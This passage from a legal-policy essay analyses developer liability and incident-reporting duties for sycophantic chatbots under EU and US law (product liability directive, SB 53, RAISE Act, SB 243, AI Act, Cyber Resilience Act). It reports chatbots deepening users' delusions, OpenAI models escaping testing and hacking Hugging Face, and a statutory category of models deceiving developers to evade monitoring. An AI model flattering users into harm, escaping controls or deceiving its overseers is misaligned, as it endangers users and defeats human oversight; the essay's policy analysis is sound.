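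The directive suits hosted models because it holds a manufacturer responsible for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, and the ability to supply updates counts as control. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The directive removes that defense if the defect comes from a later update or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A developer that introduces sycophancy in an April update, or leaves a known tendency in place, can't rely on how the model behaved at launch.

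Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can also order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as long as the disclosure is proportionate and trade secrets are protected. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions. For the lithium patient, the most useful evidence would be earlier reports and the developer's own failure rates.

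A developer may escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the developer controlled the product. This test is objective, so a developer cannot escape liability by choosing not to read its own reports. Sycophancy would rarely qualify as undiscoverable, because researchers have had tests for it since 2022.

Member states had to write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. They generally may not strengthen or weaken its protections, but they keep some choices, such as whether to limit the defense for undiscoverable defects and how far to compensate for pain and suffering. A directive does not by itself bind private companies, but if a country is late, its courts must read existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. The old directive continues to govern products already on the market by the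 deadline. A developer may therefore argue that a model it launched in November 2026 stays under the old rules even if someone is injured in 2027, though each substantial update will weaken that argument.

### Whether the law rewards not looking

If knowing about a flaw makes a developer liable, its lawyers might prefer that nobody look for flaws. A team that tests for flattery, reads complaints and records its doubts also creates evidence that could be used against the developer in a lawsuit.

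Two New York cases from the early internet show that the law can penalize a company for reviewing content. In 1991, a court dismissed a defamation claim against CompuServe over a newsletter because the company had not reviewed it and had no reason to know its contents. In 1995, another court held that Prodigy was a publisher of its users' posts, in part because it screened its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 the next year largely to remove that penalty.

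A 2008 General Motors training presentation advised employees to avoid words such as "defect" in writing. In 2014, the lawyer Anton Valukas investigated GM's long delay in recalling cars with faulty ignition switches. He found that some employees had not taken notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want them to. Avoiding records probably made the fault harder for GM's engineers to understand, and it did not protect the company, which later paid $900 million to resolve a criminal case and compensated families for 124 deaths.

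Economists have described the same incentive. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) shows that companies may investigate risks less if they must disclose what they find. In the paper's model, this happens when companies are liable only for negligence, but not under strict liability, because a company then pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the risk.

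Whether a developer saves money by looking for a flaw depends on how well it can repair what it finds. Suppose an undetected flaw will cause $100 million in injuries, and a developer that never looks has a 40% chance of having to pay for them because a court decides it should have known. Its expected cost is $40 million. If it looks, make the harsh assumption that it must pay for every injury it fails to prevent. A $10 million repair that prevents 80% of the harm brings its total cost to $30 million, so looking is cheaper. If the same repair prevents only half the harm, the total is $60 million, and not looking is cheaper. The incentive to look is therefore weakest for flaws that are hard to repair, such as sycophancy.

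The result changes if a court is more likely to find constructive knowledge, meaning that the developer should have known of the flaw. If that chance rises from 40% to 70%, not looking costs $70 million, and even the mediocre repair is worthwhile. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for an insulation worker against makers of asbestos products who had never tested their products' effect on workers. The court held that a manufacturer has the knowledge of an expert in its field and a duty to test. The consumer-product rule similarly presumes that a company knows what a diligent investigation would have found.

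Willful blindness is a more deliberate form of ignorance, and courts treat it as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that a defendant is willfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoids learning it. An executive who cancels a test because early results look bad might meet this standard, but one who never thought of testing would not.

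These doctrines reduce but do not remove the incentive to stay ignorant. A plaintiff has to prove what an inquiry would have found, which is difficult if nobody inquired. Simple carelessness is also seldom enough for punitive damages, so companies still have a reason to keep senior people uninformed. Hosted models make it easier to prove what an inquiry would have found, because an expert can run an old version years later and measure its failure rate, but only if the developer has kept that version and enough of the logs. A company that routinely deletes both can permanently prevent this testing, so courts should order it to preserve them as soon as a credible suit is likely.

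### Protection for prompt repair

A developer may also fear that repairing a flaw will look like an admission. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, if a company takes a safety measure after someone is injured, the injured person generally can't use that measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The court may admit it for other purposes, such as proving that a safer design was feasible if the company denies it.

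California gives repairs less protection than federal courts do. Its rule excludes them as proof of negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's highest court refused to apply that rule to strict liability claims over defective products. Plaintiffs in the coordinated ChatGPT cases could therefore try to use OpenAI's October 2025 safety update in their design claims, while the federal court in the Florida State University case would probably exclude it. The California court reasoned that a mass producer would not leave a product dangerous, and risk many more injuries and lawsuits, merely because a repair could be used as evidence against it. That reasoning is persuasive when a flaw has a cheap and complete remedy, but less so for sycophancy, where a partial repair leaves many possible plaintiffs and gives them new evidence.

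Hospitals have tested whether candor increases liability. After the University of Michigan's health system began admitting medical errors and offering compensation before patients sued, new lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters, Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010. The study had no control group, and malpractice claims were declining elsewhere in the state. Legal protection for apologies alone seems to achieve less than Michigan's program, which combined an apology with an explanation and an offer of money. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi found in 2019 that state laws keeping doctors' apologies out of evidence did not reduce malpractice risk, and made lawsuits more likely for doctors who do not perform surgery.

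A legislature that wanted developers to look for flaws could limit punitive damages for those that investigate a credible report on time, warn users and test whether the repair worked. Injured people would still receive full compensation, because they never agreed to pay for the incentive. A broader privilege that kept internal safety reports secret would encourage frank discussion, but it would also deny plaintiffs the records they need to prove notice.

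Even the narrower limit could protect a developer that made only a cosmetic fix. To qualify, a developer should have to produce the dated report, the failure rates before and after the change, and its notice to users. The developer should lose the protection if senior managers knew that the repair had failed and left the model running without telling anyone.

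## What statutes require once a developer knows

A court usually examines what a developer knew only after an injury, but a statute can require the developer to report a problem to an authority or repair it sooner. As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws in the United States or the European Union clearly requires the developer of an ordinary chatbot to report a behavioral flaw that has injured nobody. If a flaw puts a user in the hospital, EU rules may require a report within 15 days, but the American laws usually would not require one.

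California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones. California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which simulate a relationship with the user. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software security, is a useful comparison.

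| Law | Status in December 2026 | What starts the duty | Does a behavioral flaw count before an injury? | Whom to tell, and how soon | Must the developer repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Discovering a "critical safety incident" | No, unless the model deceives its developer in a dangerous way | State Office of Emergency Services, 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No express duty |
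| RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | Concluding, or having reason to believe, that such an incident occurred | Same as SB 53 | An office in the Department of Financial Services, 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | No express duty |
| SB 243 | In force; annual reports start July 2027 | Operating a companion chatbot | No | State Office of Suicide Prevention, once a year | Must maintain a protocol on suicide and self-harm |
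| AI Act, high-risk systems | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 | A serious incident, or a risk to health, safety or rights | Yes, if it creates such a risk | The supervising authority: at once for a risk, 15 days for most incidents, 10 for a death | Yes |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | In force | A serious incident | Not as an incident, though it may require a new risk assessment | The EU's AI Office: 15 days for serious harm to health, 10 for a death, under the Code of Practice | Must mitigate systemic risks |
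| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting in force since September 11, 2026 | An attacker exploiting a vulnerability | No | National security team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, 24 hours, then 72 | Yes, from December 2027 |

### Delays, amendments and preemption

SB 53 is the only state law on frontier models already in force. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, as does SB 315, a similar law passed by Illinois. SB 315's requirements for published safety frameworks and audits don't apply until 2028, according to the same firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

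Congress could override these state laws but has not. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard," as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can direct agencies to sue but cannot repeal a state statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since then.

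A draft House bill from June 2026 would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to continue after the November midterm elections but considers a federal standard possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). Developers therefore have to plan for the New York and Illinois deadlines.

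In Europe, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The duties for models with systemic risk began in August 2025, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines. Models already on the market before August 2025, such as GPT-4o, have until August 2027 to comply.

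### Critical safety incidents

The text of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
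- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

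Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed, and it covers deception of the developer, so a model that misleads its users for weeks does not qualify, however many users it has. Adding up the users' injuries would probably not make the flaw qualify either. If a flaw put 60 people in the hospital, the developer could argue that these were 60 incidents with one injury each. Even if a court treated them as one incident, the law does not include agreeing with a delusion in its list of conduct.

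SB 53 does not define loss of control. A lawyer would have only a weak argument that a developer has lost control of a model that keeps flattering users against the developer's published rules, because the developer can usually change or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with HH. To fall in this category, the loss of control must also cause death or bodily injury, and psychosis alone may not be a bodily injury.

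In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a much more dramatic failure than flattery. SB 53's definitions excluded the hack, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks narrowing it was a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Because the request followed a security failure, it is weak evidence that OpenAI would accept a duty to report flattery.

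The RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same list of incidents as California's law but sets a stricter deadline. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, while New York gives them 72 hours from either discovering it or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred. A developer in New York therefore cannot gain time by refusing to reach a conclusion. Illinois also allows 72 hours from a reasonable belief, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. These deadlines apply to sycophancy only if the behavior counts as an incident.

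Neither California nor New York expressly requires a developer to fix a known flaw. Both require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it, so a developer's own promise can become enforceable. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. A court would still have to decide whether a promise about manipulation belongs to a framework that the law defines in terms of catastrophic risk.

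Both laws require developers to publish a way for people to contact them, but not to reply. Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident to the state. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Under SB 53, employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents can also report a catastrophic danger anonymously within a large company, which then has to send them monthly updates. The testers who objected to HH probably would not have qualified, because they were judging the model's manner.

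Reports to California or New York are exempt from public-records laws. California must publish anonymized summaries every year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. Even if the reporting laws covered sycophancy, users might not learn which model had the flaw.

Both laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A smaller model with 200 million users would be exempt, even though the number of people at risk from a behavioral flaw depends on use. California's definitions matter elsewhere because New York rewrote its act to match them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out SB 53 affects the rest of the United States and the world.

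### Companion chatbots

SB 243 is more relevant because it regulates the relationship between a chatbot and its user. It covers systems that can sustain a relationship over many conversations and meet a person's social needs. ChatGPT can arguably do both. However, the law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, and a general assistant is hard to classify.

An operator must maintain and publish a protocol to stop its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. These duties apply all the time, so a report about the chatbot does not create a new one. However, a researcher who shows that the chatbot encourages self-harm late in long conversations has given the operator evidence that its protocol may not work. The law does not require an equivalent protocol for delusions, mania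 or dependence.

Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*, a law firm's guide, says the law took effect on January 1, 2026, and lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation plus attorney's fees. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* gives the start date as July 1, 2027, but that is when annual reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention begin. In those reports, operators will describe their protocols and state how many times they referred users to crisis services. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in danger or that the operator has become better at noticing them. New York's similar law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, also requires a protocol for suicidal thoughts.

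Later proposals in California concentrate on children. SB 300 proposed to expand SB 243 and to apply its protections for minors when an operator has actual knowledge that a user is a minor (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 300 (Padilla)*). In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills meant to protect children online, which included limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Shorter sessions could reduce the harm from a flaw that worsens over a long conversation, even if nobody has reported it, but limits for children would not protect an adult like Allan Brooks.

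The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also analyzed a 2026 chatbot bill with provisions on risk assessments and audits. Such assessments and audits could uncover a flaw before anyone is injured, which a protocol for users already in crisis cannot do.

### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property, or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. "Indirectly" matters for chatbots because the user's own decisions usually come between a conversation and an injury.

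Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The provider then has to investigate and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. A developer that wants to replace a flawed version quickly should therefore notify them first and keep a copy of the old version.

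The Commission published draft guidance on these reports in September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidance on the same subject among the Commission's tasks for 2026.

Another article of the AI Act applies even if no one has been injured. If a provider learns that its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities. If the system doesn't meet the act's requirements, the provider must also correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The attorneys general wanted similar duties for American chatbots. But an ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system, because that category covers systems used for purposes such as hiring,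 education and emergency care.

The EU AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, and to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay." The act presumes that a model is powerful enough for this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines for these reports. The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the act, while other developers have to show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the deadlines, and Meta refused to sign.

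| What the model led to | Initial report due after the developer learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The same deadlines apply if the developer reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

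The code also names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that every signatory must assess. Harmful manipulation means the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behavior by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. The description includes influence over many messages that the person cannot reasonably detect, which fits a validation spiral well. But a spiral has no strategy and usually no target, so a developer could reasonably conclude that sycophancy falls outside this category, though the code also gives risks to public mental health as an example of what signatories should consider. In either case, the developer has to assess a risk but is not obliged to report each instance of manipulation as an incident.

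Since February 2025, the AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's behavior in a way likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the objective or only the effect, and it does not require an actual injury. The word "purposefully" makes the ban hard to apply to flattery that arose by accident in training. The case for applying it would be stronger against a developer that knew about the flattery and kept it because users came back more often.

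### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to report a vulnerability when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. It must also tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. From December 2027, it must fix vulnerabilities without delay, publish a policy on coordinated disclosure and provide an address for reports.

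The act applies to products such as phone apps, including the remote computing they need to function. A chatbot offered only as a website may fall outside it, although other security rules can apply. If criminals exploit a weakness in a chatbot's phone app to read users' saved conversations, the developer must warn the authorities within a day, even if nobody has lost money. The act does not require the developer to do anything if the same app persuades users that their relatives are spying on them.

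The law treats security flaws and behavioral flaws more alike when a researcher finds a security flaw that no criminal has used. The developer does not have to report that flaw either, although it can do so voluntarily. Security law requires a report when there is evidence of an attack, even without proof that the attack injured anyone. The closest equivalent for behavior would be evidence that the model is deepening real users' delusions, whether or not any of them has needed treatment.

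### A proven flaw with no known injury

Suppose a researcher runs 300 long conversations between a widely used chatbot and simulated users with delusions. The chatbot deepens the delusion in 75 of them. The developer repeats the test and gets a similar result, but neither the researcher nor the developer knows of a real user the chatbot has harmed.

SB 53 does not require the developer to report the flaw the researcher found, because it is not a critical safety incident. The RAISE Act will not require a report after January 1 either, and Illinois's law probably won't, since it closely follows the other two. If the chatbot counts as a companion, SB 243 requires a protocol for suicidal content, but the researcher's finding is not about such content.

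The chatbot is not a high-risk system under the AI Act. If its underlying model has systemic risk, the developer still has no serious incident to report, but it must keep assessing and mitigating such risks. Under the code, it must also update its report to the AI Office if new evidence seriously undermines its earlier assessment. The researcher's result could do that, especially if the developer had assumed its model was safe in long conversations. The developer can answer that the code covers risks to society at large, but with hundreds of millions of users, a failure in a quarter of such conversations looks more like a public-health risk than that answer suggests.

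The result would change if a hospital used the same model to decide how urgently emergency patients need care, and the model accepted confused patients' assurances that they were fine. Emergency triage is a high-risk use, so from December 2027 the provider of the triage system would have to investigate the danger and inform the authorities immediately, even if no patient had come to harm.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires nothing here because there is no attacker. The developer may have to revise a confidential assessment, but no statute clearly requires it to warn users or answer the researcher.

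### The same flaw after a hospitalization

Suppose a doctor in Lyon writes to the developer that a patient has been hospitalized with psychosis after six weeks of conversation with the chatbot and, with the patient's consent, encloses the transcript.

If the model has systemic risk, the hospitalization is probably a reportable serious incident. The code expressly includes serious harm to mental health, and the developer needs only a reasonable likelihood, not proof, that the model caused the illness. The earlier research helps establish that likelihood, because the chatbot deepened delusions in a quarter of similar test conversations. The transcript shows whether it did so in this one.

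The first report would be due on day 15, counting from the doctor's letter. If the incident was still unresolved, updates would be due by about days 43 and 71. If the developer resolved the incident by completing a repair on day 80, the final report would be due by day 140. If someone died, the first report would be due on day 10 instead. Meta did not sign the code, so it would have to report without undue delay under the act itself.

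The high-risk rules would still not apply to an ordinary chatbot. If they did, the report could still go to the AI Office, because the Digital Omnibus gives that office exclusive supervision of systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Cyber Resilience Act would still not apply, because flattery is not an attack, even when it leads to an injury.

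If the patient lived in Los Angeles, the developer would probably have nothing to report under SB 53, because one hospitalization is far below the threshold for a catastrophe and an agreeable model is not out of control in any ordinary sense. The patient could sue under SB 243 if a violation of that law caused the injury, but the operator's annual count of referrals might not include a patient who never mentioned suicide.

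It is less clear whether the AI Act would require a report about the patient in Los Angeles. For high-risk systems, reports go to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred, which suggests a focus on harm within the EU. The reporting duty for models with systemic risk has no such wording. A cautious developer would report anyway, since people in Lyon may be using the same version.

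### What a broader duty could look like

The largest gap in these laws is that they don't require a developer to report a proven flaw before the first known injury, when a report could prevent the most harm. In the United States, this gap continues after the injury. The Cyber Resilience Act requires software makers to warn people who used a flawed version, but none of these laws requires the same of the developer of an ordinary chatbot. The person who reported the flaw has no right to be told the outcome.

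An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, offers one model for a broader duty. As introduced, it applies to large chatbot providers as well as frontier developers, and it would have the state's attorney general set up a way for companies and the public to report chatbot safety incidents. An attorney general already enforces consumer-protection law, so that office may be better suited than an emergency-management agency to handle reports about flattery.

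Opponents of a broader duty have a strong argument that it would produce too many reports to handle. If relatives or doctors blamed ChatGPT in just one in a thousand of the estimated 560,000 cases a week of possible psychosis or mania among its users, OpenAI would have 560 allegations to report every week. The US Food and Drug Administration receives more than two million reports about medical devices a year and cautions that a report does not prove the device caused the harm. The agency has specialists and decades of experience, which a new AI office would lack.

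A vague duty would make this worse, because companies would report trivial behavior to protect themselves. Hochul objected that the original RAISE Act would impose "broad compliance obligations" on large models "without adequate specificity," and sycophancy is harder to define than model theft. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. On that view, a statutory failure rate for flattery might soon become obsolete.

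Duplicate reporting is also a problem, because engineers who have to explain one incident, such as a hospitalization, to several offices have less time to repair the model. California and New York already give developers different deadlines for the same incidents. The law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes New York's act as another unique state standard, in tension with the federal effort to replace a patchwork of state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the two acts also differ in scope, since New York's exempts universities and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state.

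Existing laws partly address duplicate requirements. California and New York can let a developer meet its duty by following an equivalent federal rule, though New York also requires a copy of each report. The AI Act narrows the duty to report incidents for some high-risk systems that are already subject to equivalent reporting rules. New York will charge large developers the cost of running its new office, so taxpayers would not have to fund the staff who read the reports.

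The volume objection is persuasive against a duty to report every allegation, but much less so against a duty to report each serious flaw once. If ten large developers each confirmed five such flaws a year, regulators would receive 50 reports. Each report could give the affected versions, the measured failure rate, any known injuries and the planned remedy, and developers could add later cases as updates. A developer might delay confirming a flaw to avoid reporting it. New York's test would limit that if a legislature applied it to flaws, because the reporting period would start once the developer had facts supporting a reasonable belief that the flaw existed. If the developer's own staff reproduced the researcher's 75 failures, that would be enough to start the period.
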